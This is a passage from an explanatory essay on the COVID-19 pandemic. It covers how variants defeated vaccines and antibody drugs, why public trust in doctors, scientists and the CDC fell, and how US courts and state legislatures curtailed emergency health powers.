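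*Map shows where COVID cases surging amid Perijove variant spread* (Edwards and Skinner, 2026) reports that PJ.2.1, nicknamed Perijove, rose from 6.6% of Canadian samples in mid-August to 45.5% in late October, and from 1.4% to 13.8% of American samples between August and October. The Canadian figures imply a growth advantage of about 0.035 a day, a seventh of Omicron's advantage over Delta. Even at that rate, a variant would go from 1% to 50% of samples in about four months, while the American vaccine update cycle takes a year.

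A vaccine still helps when it targets a close relative of the circulating variant. The FDA's briefing cites a study of American veterans in which the LP.8.1 vaccine reduced emergency and urgent care visits for COVID-19 by 57% about four weeks after vaccination, although XFG had largely replaced LP.8.1 by then. WHO's *Risk Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Variant Under Monitoring* (2026) reports that antibodies from people given the LP.8.1 and XFG vaccines also neutralised PJ.2.1 in the laboratory, and it rates the variant's additional risk as low, with low confidence. Late vaccine updates therefore matter most after a jump like Omicron and much less while the virus changes gradually. Only about 14% of American adults had been vaccinated for the season by late October 2026, so low uptake is probably a bigger problem than an imperfect match.

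Targeting an unusual variant would also be risky. In slides for the May meeting, the FDA warned that a vaccine based on BA.3.2 might produce a weaker response to the JN.1 family, which was still causing most infections.

### The loss of the antibody drugs

A monoclonal antibody drug consists of copies of one antibody, which attaches to a small site on the spike protein and stops the virus from entering cells. Doctors gave these drugs to high-risk patients, and at first they worked very well. In a trial described in *HIV and COVID-19 Co-Infection*, 3 of 291 patients who received sotrovimab were hospitalized or died, compared with 21 of 292 who received a placebo.

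| Product | US authorisation | Variants that defeated it | End of use | Full months in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamlanivimab | 9 November 2020 | Beta, Gamma | 16 April 2021 | 5 |
| Casirivimab and imdevimab | 21 November 2020 | Omicron BA.1 | 24 January 2022 | 14 |
| Bamlanivimab and etesevimab | 9 February 2021 | Beta, Gamma, Omicron BA.1 | 24 January 2022 | 11 |
| Sotrovimab | 26 May 2021 | Omicron BA.2 | 5 April 2022 | 10 |
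| Evusheld (for prevention) | 8 December 2021 | BQ.1, XBB and others | 26 January 2023 | 13 |
| Bebtelovimab | 11 February 2022 | BQ.1, BQ.1.1 | 30 November 2022 | 9 |

After the FDA withdrew bebtelovimab's authorisation, the United States had no authorised antibody treatment that targeted the virus. BQ.1 and BQ.1.1 had risen from about 9% to 44% of American cases in four weeks, according to The Medical Letter. Their growth advantage was only 0.07 a day, less than a third of Omicron's over Delta, but developers couldn't produce a replacement in weeks. Even the first antibody took 165 days to go from first clinical trial to authorisation, based on the dates in *Development of therapeutic antibodies for the treatment of diseases*.

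The trial behind Evusheld's authorisation found 77% fewer symptomatic infections, but it took place before Omicron. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for EVUSHELD* (2023) explains that tests showed the drug was less active against the first Omicron variants, so the agency doubled the dose in February 2022 to compensate. Later variants reduced the activity of both its antibodies more than 1,000-fold, which no practical dose could offset.

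Doctors had no quick test to show which variant a patient had, so the FDA based its decisions about antibody drugs on how common resistant variants were. In December 2021 it stopped the use of bamlanivimab and etesevimab in states where resistant variants caused more than 5% of infections, according to *Evolution of Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Therapeutic Antibodies*. For Evusheld it set the limit at 90%, because people who respond poorly to vaccines had no other preventive drug.

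Combining two antibodies should make escape much harder if escaping each one takes a separate mutation. If each mutation occurs in one virus particle in a million, only one in a trillion has both by chance. But a single mutation, Q493R, conferred resistance to both bamlanivimab and etesevimab.

Sotrovimab's developers tried to prevent variants from escaping the drug by targeting a site that the virus shares with its relatives, on the theory that the site couldn't change without harming the virus. The drug kept most of its potency against Omicron BA.1 but lost almost all of it against BA.2. The site had changed little in the past, but that was weak evidence that it couldn't change.

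Antibody drugs can remain useful only if companies keep replacing them. People with weakened immune systems had no authorised preventive antibody for about 14 months, until the FDA authorised Pemgarda in March 2024. Its maker, Invivyd, plans to apply for approval of a successor, VYD2311, in early 2027 (Waldron, 2026, *Invivyd aims for Q1’27 submission after Pemgarda successor shows potential*).

### Why antivirals and T cells held up better

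Antiviral drugs remained available when the antibodies failed. Nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of Paxlovid, blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to cut its proteins into working parts. Remdesivir and molnupiravir interfere with how the virus copies its genetic code. In January 2023, The Medical Letter expected all three to keep working against BQ.1, BQ.1.1 and XBB.1. Many mutations that would help the virus resist these drugs also damage its ability to reproduce, whereas the outer parts of the spike can change a lot and still work.

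The virus has also been under less selective pressure to resist Paxlovid than to evade antibodies. Almost everyone now has antibodies against the spike, so a variant that evades them gains an advantage in nearly every person it reaches. Few people take Paxlovid, and those who do usually take it for only five days. Laboratory studies have found mutations that make the virus resistant to nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Paxlovid, so the drug might not stay effective as long if far more people used it.

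T cells provide a broader defence than antibodies. They recognise short fragments of viral proteins on the surface of infected cells, and different people's T cells recognise different fragments, so no single mutation can evade them in everyone. Keeton and colleagues (*Nature*, 2022) found that vaccinated or previously infected people kept about 70–80% of their T-cell response to the spike against Omicron. T cells usually can't prevent an infection, because they act only after the virus has entered cells, but they can stop it from becoming severe. Their contribution to lasting protection is hard to measure because vaccination also leaves memory cells that can make new antibodies.

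### Protection against infection and against death

Two large studies from early 2022 show how differently Omicron affected protection against symptoms and against severe illness. *Covid-19 Vaccine Effectiveness against the Omicron (B.1.1.529) Variant*, by Andrews and colleagues, covered symptomatic infections in England. Thompson and colleagues studied hospital admissions in ten American states for the CDC.

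| Outcome and vaccination | Effectiveness against Delta | Effectiveness against Omicron |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, 2–4 weeks after two Pfizer doses | 91% | 66% |
| Symptoms, 25 weeks or more after two Pfizer doses | 63% | 9% |
| Hospital admission, about six months or more after two mRNA doses | 81% | 57% |
| Hospital admission, after three mRNA doses | 94% | 90% |

Some of the loss in vaccine protection was due to time rather than the new variant. Protection against symptoms from the older Delta variant fell from 91% to 63% within about six months. The estimates of protection against hospitalization with Omicron may also be too low, because during such a large wave many patients with COVID-19 were in hospital mainly for something else.

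Protection against death held up even better. In Hong Kong's Omicron wave, McMenamin and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that two doses of Pfizer's vaccine prevented 89% of severe and fatal cases among people aged 60 and over, and two doses of CoronaVac prevented 70%. With three doses of either vaccine, the figure was about 98%, even though both targeted the original virus from Wuhan. Omicron's lower severity compared with Delta can't explain these results, because the study compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same wave.

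To say that the virus won is therefore too strong, but it did defeat the hope of stopping transmission with vaccines alone. In a simple model, a vaccine that prevents a share *e* of infections and their onward spread can push R below 1 only if the share of people vaccinated exceeds

*c* = (1 − 1/R)/*e*

With R at 2.5 and *e* at 0.9, vaccinating 67% of people is enough to end an outbreak. With R at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the formula gives 160%, which is impossible. These values are illustrative and leave out immunity from infection, but they show why a vaccine can become unable to end an outbreak while it still prevents most deaths.

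### When a defence can keep up

A defence fails when the threat changes faster than people can update the defence, unless it targets something that the threat can't easily change. Suppose a new variant weakens a defence every *V* months, and updating it takes *U* months, which is less than *V*. If the defence keeps a share *k* of its original effectiveness *e* in the meantime, its average effectiveness is

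*E* = *e*(1 − (1 − *k*)*U*/*V*)

If variants escape a defence every 12 months (*V*) and updating it takes 9 months (*U*), an antibody that loses all its effect after each escape (*k* = 0) averages 25% of its original effectiveness. A defence that keeps 90% of its effect averages about 93%. Cutting the update time to three months raises these averages to 75% and about 98%, so faster updates help a narrow defence much more than a broad one. If updating takes longer than the time between escapes, each new version of a narrow defence is out of date when it arrives, while a broad defence keeps most of its effect, though repeated escapes can weaken it.

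Broad protection also has limits. T cells make infections less severe but do little to stop the virus from spreading, and sotrovimab showed how easily developers can mistake a changeable target for a fixed one. A human attacker could make that mistake more harmful by deliberately searching for such a weakness.

Regulators can shorten the time it takes to update narrow defences. The FDA authorised the 2022 boosters without waiting for human trials of the exact formula, relying partly on trials of a similar Omicron vaccine. It later took a similar approach to Pemgarda, comparing the antibody levels the drug produced with those of an earlier drug from the same company that had worked in a trial. Companies could then replace an antibody without waiting for hundreds of people to fall ill in a trial, although they would still have to manufacture the replacement before the next variant took over.

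## Why public trust fell and what it cost

A quickly updated vaccine protects only the people who take it, and few American adults had taken the latest COVID-19 vaccine by late October 2026. People who distrust health advice are less likely to follow it, and Americans trust doctors, scientists and health agencies less than they did in spring 2020. Trust in each fell at a different time, and the timing is some of the best evidence of why it fell.

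### Trust as a predictor of infections

The readiness rankings that put the United States first did not predict infections. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories up to the end of September 2021. They adjusted each country's infection rate for altitude, season, income and other conditions that officials can't readily change. They also adjusted the share of infected people who died, mainly for age. They tested 28 measures against the adjusted figures, one at a time. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of those tests would probably look significant by chance, so they set a much stricter one. Neither preparedness scores nor measures of healthcare capacity predicted better results.

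Infection rates were lower in countries where more people trusted the government, and the link was stronger for trust in other people. If these links are causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 12.9% of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3%. Trust in other people may matter more because staying at home seems pointless if nobody else does it. Trust in science had no significant link with infections, and no kind of trust predicted what share of infected people died.

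The 40% figure is hard to take literally. National averages can't show whether trusting people caught the virus less often. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption and inequality, and because the researchers tested each measure separately, the estimate for trust may reflect those differences. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so in some countries a successful response may have raised trust rather than resulted from it. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids this problem by using surveys from 2002 to 2018, and it still finds lower mortality where Americans trusted each other more.

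The apparent failure of the preparedness scores may also be partly due to differences in reporting. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that better-prepared countries recorded more of their infections and deaths, which makes them look worse in comparisons. Bollyky and colleagues used estimates corrected for under-reporting, but the corrections come from models and may not remove all of the bias. Countries with more trust in healthcare workers also had more complete records, so any remaining bias probably hides some of the benefit of trust.

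Trust probably reduced infections partly through vaccination, since among richer countries, those with more trust had higher vaccine coverage. But higher trust was already associated with fewer infections in the first ten months of the pandemic, before vaccines were available, so vaccination can't be the whole explanation.

### Doctors, scientists and the CDC

*Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) is the largest American survey of trust in doctors, with 443,455 respondents. The table compares it with Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026).

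| Group | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and hospitals | "A lot" of trust | 71.5% (April 2020) | 40.1% (January 2024) |
| Scientists | At least a fair amount of confidence | 87% (April 2020) | 77% (October 2025) |
| Medical scientists | At least a fair amount of confidence | 89% (April 2020) | 79% (October 2025) |
| CDC | Trust in its health recommendations | 77% (spring 2025) | 50% (spring 2026) |

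The figures for doctors, which look the most alarming of the longer trends, count only people with "a lot" of trust. In mid-2023 another 47% of respondents had some trust, and only 11% had little or none. The question also changed. Until August 2022 it was whether doctors and hospitals would do the right thing about the coronavirus outbreak, and after that it was whether they would do what is right in general. People who answered both versions tended to give similar answers, but the averages could still differ.

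April 2020 was also an unusual starting point, because many people admired doctors more than ever. Pew Research Center (2026) found the same effect for medical scientists. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in them rose from 24% in 2016 to 35% in 2019 and 43% in April 2020. By October 2025 it had fallen to 29%, still above its 2016 level.

Trust in doctors fell in every demographic group that Perlis and colleagues examined. Confidence in scientists fell mainly among Republicans, by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021, and has since been fairly steady. Black Americans have about as much confidence in scientists as they did five years ago.

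Trust in the CDC fell in two stages. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* quotes the president of the polling organisation KFF as saying that 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the agency in 2020. In the Harvard polls, overall trust stayed at around 75% from 2022 to 2025. Over the following year, after the new administration had changed the leadership of the federal health agencies, trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans.

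Polls differ on the size of this second fall. KFF (2026) found in January that 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. Harvard asked two months later, and about health recommendations in general. But KFF also recorded a steep fall among Democrats, from 88% in September 2023.

### Explanations for the decline

Confidence in medical scientists didn't collapse immediately after US officials reversed their advice on masks, though many people blame that reversal for the loss of trust. In late February 2020 the surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, saying they weren't effective for ordinary people, and on 3 April the CDC recommended cloth ones. Pew recorded its highest confidence in medical scientists later that month. The share of people with a great deal of confidence had slipped by only three points by November, to 40%,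 but dropped to 29% by December 2021. The reversal may still have made people readier to doubt later advice.

The main cause of medical scientists' loss of public trust probably occurred in 2021. School closures fit that timing better than masks do, since many American districts kept classrooms closed into that spring, but there is little direct evidence that closures reduced trust. When Perlis and colleagues asked 200 people in 2023 why they distrusted doctors and hospitals, 35% mentioned putting money before patients and 27.5% mentioned poor care or negligence. Both are old complaints about American medicine that have little to do with school closures.

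President Biden also made an overconfident statement about vaccines in July 2021, when he said that vaccinated people wouldn't catch COVID-19. Within a week the CDC warned that they could spread the Delta variant and asked many of them to wear masks indoors again. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, and almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of these people had found the communication incomprehensible, and about 61% thought key information was missing. But everyone in the sample was already hesitant, and people often misjudge the reasons for their own opinions.

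The evidence for partisanship is stronger. *The health costs of losing political representation* summarises research showing that areas with more Republicans did less distancing, that the conservative channel Fox News influenced distancing, and that party was the best predictor of who wore a mask. The recent collapse in trust among Democrats shows that the effect isn't limited to Republicans. That collapse needn't reflect blind loyalty, because the CDC's advice changed along with its leaders. In January 2026 the agency announced a reduced childhood vaccine schedule, and Health Secretary Kennedy predicted the change would "rebuild trust in public health". KFF found that among people who had heard about it, 53% trusted federal health agencies less as a result and 14% trusted them more.

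Misinformation can't easily explain this latest fall in trust. Belief in four false claims about vaccines stayed fairly stable from June 2023 to June 2026, according to KFF, while trust in the CDC dropped sharply. Misinformation may have mattered more for the people who refused vaccines from the start. *Conspiratorial thinking as a precursor to opposition to COVID-19 vaccination* traces some of their opposition to beliefs that researchers began measuring in 2018, before the pandemic.

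A long-running survey described in *The surprising truth about trust in science* shows no long slide in trust before the pandemic, although some people see the decline as part of a longer loss of faith in institutions. For 50 years more than 80% of Americans had at least some confidence in the scientific community, and the share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply only in 2022. Part of the loss wasn't specific to science, since confidence in all eight groups that Pew asked about fell between 2020 and 2023.

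Partisanship best explains which Americans lost confidence in scientists and in the CDC, and when. It explains much less about the loss of trust in doctors, which happened in every group. Overpromising probably made the losses worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Macedo and Lee's criticism of the experts

The best-known academic critique of the experts is *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee. They argue that policymakers abandoned years of planning that had cast doubt on measures such as lockdowns. They also argue that experts ignored the costs of these measures and claimed a consensus in public while admitting in private that the evidence was limited. In a 2025 Undark interview, *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?*, they urge academics and journalists to examine their own role in the pandemic response.

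Some of the treatment of lockdown critics is hard to defend. In October 2020, three scientists proposed protecting old people while others returned to normal life. The director of the National Institutes of Health privately called them "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a devastating public rebuttal. Their plan had serious problems, including how to protect old people who live with younger relatives, but officials could have explained those problems without disparaging the scientists. A sympathetic review from the Civitas Institute also recounts how Stanford's faculty senate censured Scott Atlas, a member of the White House task force who opposed lockdowns.

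Macedo and Lee also say they found no evidence that social distancing, school closures and stay-at-home orders reduced deaths, according to Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025). This claim is much less convincing. Severe outbreaks led to both stricter rules and more voluntary caution, so simply comparing strict and lenient places can hide a real effect. Australia and New Zealand, which combined closed borders with lockdowns, had fewer deaths than expected before they had vaccines.

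*Macedo and Lee's In Covid's Wake* (2025), a review on a legal blog, finds the book most effective when it criticises the overconfidence of medical and scientific elites and "far more dubious" about the decisions themselves. It also raises the question of what standard to judge those decisions by. In March 2020 officials had to choose before good evidence existed, and waiting for it would also have been a choice. By autumn 2020 they had much less excuse for not reviewing the downsides of their policies. The case against long school closures is therefore stronger than the case against the first lockdowns. Education Next's *Covid Crimes*, a favourable review, criticises officials for pushing school closures and masks on evidence that was "thin at best".

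### What distrust cost

The clearest sign that the loss of trust led to deaths comes from Ohio and Florida. For *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (2023), Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz matched 538,159 deaths from 2018 to 2021 with 2017 voter files and estimated excess deaths for each party, county and age group.

Until the end of March 2021, Republicans and Democrats had almost the same rate of excess deaths. From April to December, when all adults could get a vaccine, deaths were 25.8% above the expected level among Republicans and 18.1% above it among Democrats. The gap was widest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost absent in those with the highest.

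Wallace and colleagues didn't know who was vaccinated, so they couldn't directly test whether vaccination explained the gap in excess deaths between Republicans and Democrats. The two groups might also differ in health, income or insurance, but those differences should have produced a gap in the first year too, unless they mattered more with Delta. The gap appeared mainly in Ohio, and in Florida it was small and mostly not statistically significant. The researchers also identified voters' parties by registration in Florida but by which party's primary they had voted in in Ohio. Vaccination is still the most likely main cause, but the result may not hold for the whole country.

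The lack of a gap between Republican and Democratic voters in the first year gives some support to Macedo and Lee, because Republicans were reportedly less careful about distancing. But neighbours infect each other regardless of party, so comparing voters within the same counties would hide much of the benefit of distancing. It would hide less of the benefit of a vaccine that prevents severe illness, because such a vaccine mainly protects the person who takes it.

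Distrust may also harm people's health in ways unrelated to COVID-19. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) used data from a long-running study of Americans who were mostly in their early forties by 2022. Between 2020 and 2022, about 0.2% of those who called themselves very liberal died of disease. The rate was 1.1 percentage points higher among those who called themselves very conservative. Excluding COVID-19 deaths, the difference was about 0.8 points, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. In a separate survey, people on the right trusted their own doctor less and were less likely to follow the doctor's advice. Each difference was only about three points on a 100-point scale, so distrust of doctors is at best a partial explanation.

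People who trust doctors are also more likely to get vaccinated. Among unvaccinated people who answered two consecutive surveys by Perlis and colleagues, those who trusted doctors a lot had about two to four times the odds of getting a COVID-19 vaccine before the second survey. In spring 2023, 69% of people with a lot of trust had gotten or planned to get a flu vaccine, compared with 46% of everyone else.

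Childhood vaccination has fallen too. According to the CDC, the share of American kindergartners with both doses of the measles vaccine dropped from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, so the share without both doses grew by more than half. Communities generally need about 95% coverage to prevent measles outbreaks. The country had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over three decades. Distrust from the pandemic is only one possible cause, because the largest outbreak that year began in a part of West Texas where vaccination was already low before COVID-19.

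Most parents haven't turned against vaccines. In the 2026 Harvard poll, 77% of adults thought schools should require childhood vaccines, about the same as in 2021. But the share who consider these vaccines very safe had fallen from 70% to 57%. According to KFF, nearly half of parents who skip or delay their children's vaccines are unsure whether common vaccine myths are true, so clear information might still persuade them.

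### Candour in Denmark and in experiments

Denmark kept public trust through most of the pandemic. In *Denmark appears to have beaten covid-19 for now*, an article for Good Authority, the political scientists Michael Bang Petersen and Alexander Bor report that over 90% of Danes trusted the national health authorities. By September 2021, 95% of people aged 50 and over were fully vaccinated. *Denmark only EU country where trust in national government increased* reports that average trust in government across the European Union fell from 4.6 to 3.9 on a ten-point scale between summer 2020 and spring 2021, while in Denmark it rose by half a point.

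In March 2021 Danish officials suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine because of rare blood clots, and later dropped both it and Janssen's from the public programme. They explained that with the epidemic under control and the most vulnerable people already vaccinated, the side effects posed a greater risk to Danes than the virus did. The decision delayed vaccination by several weeks, but it doesn't seem to have damaged confidence in the remaining vaccines. The opposition parties also helped maintain trust. They fought the government over its order to kill all the country's farmed mink and over its reopening plan, but settled both disputes by negotiation. Petersen advised the government, so he isn't a neutral judge of its success, and Denmark had unusually high trust to begin with.

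Experiments provide better evidence about the effects of candour. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested different descriptions of a vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some were vague and reassuring, while others openly disclosed good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it reduced trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories. Petersen argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that doubts based on real drawbacks at least give officials something specific to discuss.

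A British trial in April 2021 compared a message designed to persuade people to get vaccinated with a balanced account of the evidence. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that people found the balanced account no less trustworthy, and that those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found the balanced account slightly more trustworthy.

These experiments measured reactions to a single message, so they can't show whether the trust lasts until the next emergency. The loss of willingness would also do more harm in some places than in others. Denmark could drop two vaccines with relatively little risk because it had others and few people were catching the virus. A country with only one vaccine and a wave under way would lose more lives to the same hesitation.

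## How courts and legislatures cut back emergency powers

In March 2020, American officials had broad legal powers to make health advice mandatory when people ignored it. Since then, courts have struck down some of the pandemic's most far-reaching orders, and many state legislatures have limited how long emergencies can last, restrained local health officers or banned mandates. A ban on mandates restricts officials from the first day of an outbreak, unlike a time limit, which has little effect in the first weeks.

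### Powers before the pandemic

In 1902 the health board of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated against smallpox or pay a $5 fine (about $140 in 2020 dollars). Henning Jacobson refused. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), reasoning that a community may defend itself against an epidemic and that a legislature may leave the details to a local board. The justices also said courts should intervene if a health measure has "no real or substantial relation" to its purpose, plainly violates a constitutional right, or goes far beyond what the danger requires.

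This authority, called the police power, belongs to the states. *Following the Science?* notes that 42 of the 50 governors told people to stay at home in a 19-day period. The federal government's narrower health powers come mostly from its authority over trade between states and with other countries. The powers the health secretary gains by declaring an emergency do not include closing restaurants. *Ending of the COVID-19 Related Public and National Health Emergency Declarations* lists these powers, such as issuing grants, signing contracts, sending staff and waiving some rules.

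Most states had emergency laws that let a governor act first and consult legislators later. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, legal scholars at the Center for Law and the Public's Health drafted *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001) for the CDC to help states strengthen such laws. Governors had mostly used emergency powers for storms and floods, which pass quickly. In 2020 they kept using these powers for months, and people began to sue.

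### How long a governor can act alone

On 16 April 2020 Andrea Palm, who ran Wisconsin's health department, ordered people to stay at home until 26 May, with up to 30 days in jail for violations. She relied on a law that let her department take all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases. The Wisconsin Supreme Court threw out almost all of the order by four votes to three in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020). The majority decided that an order covering everyone in the state was a "rule", so Palm should have used the state's emergency rulemaking procedure. Emergency rules last 150 days, but a committee of legislators can suspend them.

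The majority also decided that Palm's department had no power to confine everyone, forbid travel or close businesses in general, whatever procedure it used. A Wisconsin health secretary can therefore no longer impose a statewide lockdown under that law. The court did leave in place the part of the order that closed schools.

The ruling left the governor's own 60-day emergency powers in place. The majority compared them to the power to fight a forest fire, when there is no time for debate, and said a governor can't rely on them indefinitely in a pandemic that lasts for months. In March 2021 the same court ended the state's mask mandate because Governor Tony Evers had repeatedly declared emergencies over the same pandemic.

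Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, had two emergency laws available. A 1976 law required the legislature's approval after 28 days, while a 1945 law had no time limit. She asked for 70 more days, but legislators extended the emergency only to 30 April 2020. That day she ended the emergency and immediately declared it again, while also relying on the 1945 law. The Michigan Supreme Court justices unanimously agreed that she couldn't restart the 28 days this way (*In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court*, 2020).

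The Michigan Supreme Court split four to three over the state's 1945 emergency powers law. The majority held that the law gave away the legislature's own power, because it let a governor regulate almost anything for as long as she liked if her orders were "reasonable" and "necessary". The dissenters thought those words were as precise as a law about unknown emergencies could be. Both sides have a point. Nobody in 1945 could have listed the right measures against COVID-19, but a legislature three months into the pandemic could use what it had learned to write a more specific law.

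Since the ruling, a Michigan governor has needed the legislature's consent to extend emergency powers beyond 28 days. But within days, the state's health department reimposed mask rules and limits on gatherings under a different law, which dates to the 1918 influenza pandemic. Wisconsin could not do the same because its supreme court had ruled that the state's health department lacked that power. How much such a ruling restricts officials therefore depends on the state's other laws.

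### Limits on religious services

In autumn 2020 New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, limited religious services to 10 people in "red" zones, where the virus was spreading most, and to 25 in "orange" zones. Businesses the state considered essential, including acupuncture clinics and campgrounds, had no limit in either zone. The U.S. Supreme Court blocked the limits on religious services in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, and the majority wrote that "even in a pandemic, the Constitution cannot be put away and forgotten".

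The justices applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. New York's limits failed because milder ones were available, such as tying attendance to the size of the building. Almost all of the 26 Catholic churches immediately affected had at least 500 seats. By the time of the ruling, Cuomo had moved the areas to a "yellow" zone, which allowed half of normal capacity, but the majority acted anyway because he could change them back at any time.

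*Tandon v. Newsom* (April 2021) went further. California had limited both religious and secular gatherings in private homes to three households. Network for Public Health Law's *Tandon v. Newsom* explains that the majority required strict scrutiny whenever a state treats "any comparable secular activity more favorably than religious exercise", and judged comparability by the risk of infection. The majority compared prayer meetings at home with shops and hair salons. Justice Elena Kagan objected that the fair comparison was with secular gatherings at home, which California had treated the same way.

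Officials can still limit worship, but if they restrict it more than a secular activity of similar risk, the restriction must now pass strict scrutiny. Every exemption for a business therefore creates a legal risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise a governor to close almost everything or very little. This is awkward because officials use exemptions to reduce the harm lockdowns cause.

### What federal agencies can order

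The CDC banned many evictions in 2020, reasoning that evicted people would move in with others and spread the virus. It relied on a 1944 law that allows measures necessary to stop diseases spreading between states and mentions inspection, fumigation and pest control as examples. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (August 2021), the Supreme Court ended the ban. The majority said an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of such economic and political importance. The CDC can still quarantine people under that law but can no longer use it to regulate housing.

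In January 2022, the US Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that required employers with at least 100 staff to make their workers either get vaccinated or take weekly tests and wear masks. The rule, issued by the workplace safety agency OSHA, would have applied to about 84 million people. In *NFIB v. OSHA*, the court reasoned that Congress had given the agency power over dangers at work, while people could catch COVID-19 anywhere. OSHA can no longer require vaccination or testing for workers in general, but it can probably still regulate jobs with an unusual risk of infection, such as laboratory research.

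In *Biden v. Missouri* the Supreme Court allowed a vaccination rule for about 10 million workers at hospitals and other facilities that receive money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. Congress had authorised the health secretary to attach conditions to this money to protect patients. Federal officials can therefore still require vaccination where a law lets them set patient-safety conditions on federal funding.

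These rulings interpret statutes, so Congress could reverse them by passing clearer ones. But a new law could take months, and so far Congress hasn't passed one.

### What state legislatures changed

*Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022*, a Temple University study, counted 1,531 state bills on public health authority between January 2021 and May 2022. Of the 191 that became law, 65 reduced emergency authority and 17 expanded it. Many of the others regulated particular measures, and 30 barred local governments from using them. *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022) counted 21 states with new limits on the emergency orders of governors or state health officials.

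Time limits and legislative vetoes are the mildest changes. In May 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and legislators can end one sooner without the governor's signature. This required an amendment because the state's highest court had ruled in 2020 that the governor could veto a resolution ending a declaration. Kentucky limited many emergency orders to 30 days unless the legislature approves a longer period. Ohio's Senate Bill 22 ends an emergency after 90 days unless legislators extend it, and lets them end it after 30.

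Republicans led most, but not all, of these efforts. Route Fifty's *The States With New Restrictions on Public Health Emergency Powers* (2021) lists New York and New Jersey, where Democrats controlled the legislature, among the states that restricted their governors in early 2021. In Ohio, Republican legislators overrode a Republican governor's veto.

Limits on local health officers can matter more in the first days of an outbreak. The Ohio law lets a local health board quarantine or isolate only people whom a doctor has diagnosed and their direct contacts. When most people with COVID-19 had no diagnosis, this rule would have excluded almost everyone who was spreading the virus. Of the 19 states that had passed limits by November 2021, 11 restricted all three of the governor, the state health agency and local health agencies (Petrie-Flom Center, 2022). This makes it harder for one level of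 government to step in when another can't act. In Wisconsin, Dane County did step in, adopting nearly all of Palm's order shortly after the court rejected it (Axley, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Invalidates Safer at Home Order*).

Bans on mandates are the most restrictive limits on emergency powers. Idaho passed the broadest one in April 2025. Axios' *Idaho restricts vaccine mandates* (2025) calls it the first of its kind and links it to growing distrust of vaccines. The law covers any "medical intervention", which the bill defines to include a device, a drug or an "action taken to diagnose, prevent, or cure a disease" (Idaho Reports, 2025), so it applies to tests and masks as well as vaccines. Businesses can't refuse customers for not using a medical intervention, and state and local officials can't require anyone to use one unless federal law does.

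The Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Medical Freedom Act* makes exceptions for employers that receive Medicare or Medicaid money, which can still require staff vaccination, and for the state's existing school vaccination rules. Schools can also send sick children home, which legislators made explicit after the governor vetoed an earlier version. But nobody may exclude a healthy person during an outbreak because of their vaccination status. Children with measles can infect others for about four days before the rash appears, so a school that waits for visible illness will often act too late.

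Attempts to go further have had mixed results. Florida's surgeon general called in 2025 for an end to all of the state's vaccine mandates, but by June 2026 the campaign to end school mandates was "dead for now", according to *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* (Sheridan, 2026). Two months later, the state's health officials proposed dropping four vaccines from the school requirements (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida proposes dropping 4 vaccines from school entry requirements*, 2026). Officials can drop vaccines that their department added, but not those that the legislature wrote into law, including the measles and polio vaccines.

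### The case for limits

Supporters of limits argue that emergency powers are meant for the period before a legislature can meet, and that legislatures had had plenty of time to meet by summer 2020. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2020) presents the Wisconsin ruling as a reminder that limits on officials' powers can protect liberty, just as specific constitutional rights can. ALEC's *Emergency Power Limitation Act*, a model bill from a network of mostly conservative state legislators, would require emergency orders to be narrowly tailored and courts to review them quickly. Statewide orders that infringe constitutional rights would expire soon unless the legislature ratified them.

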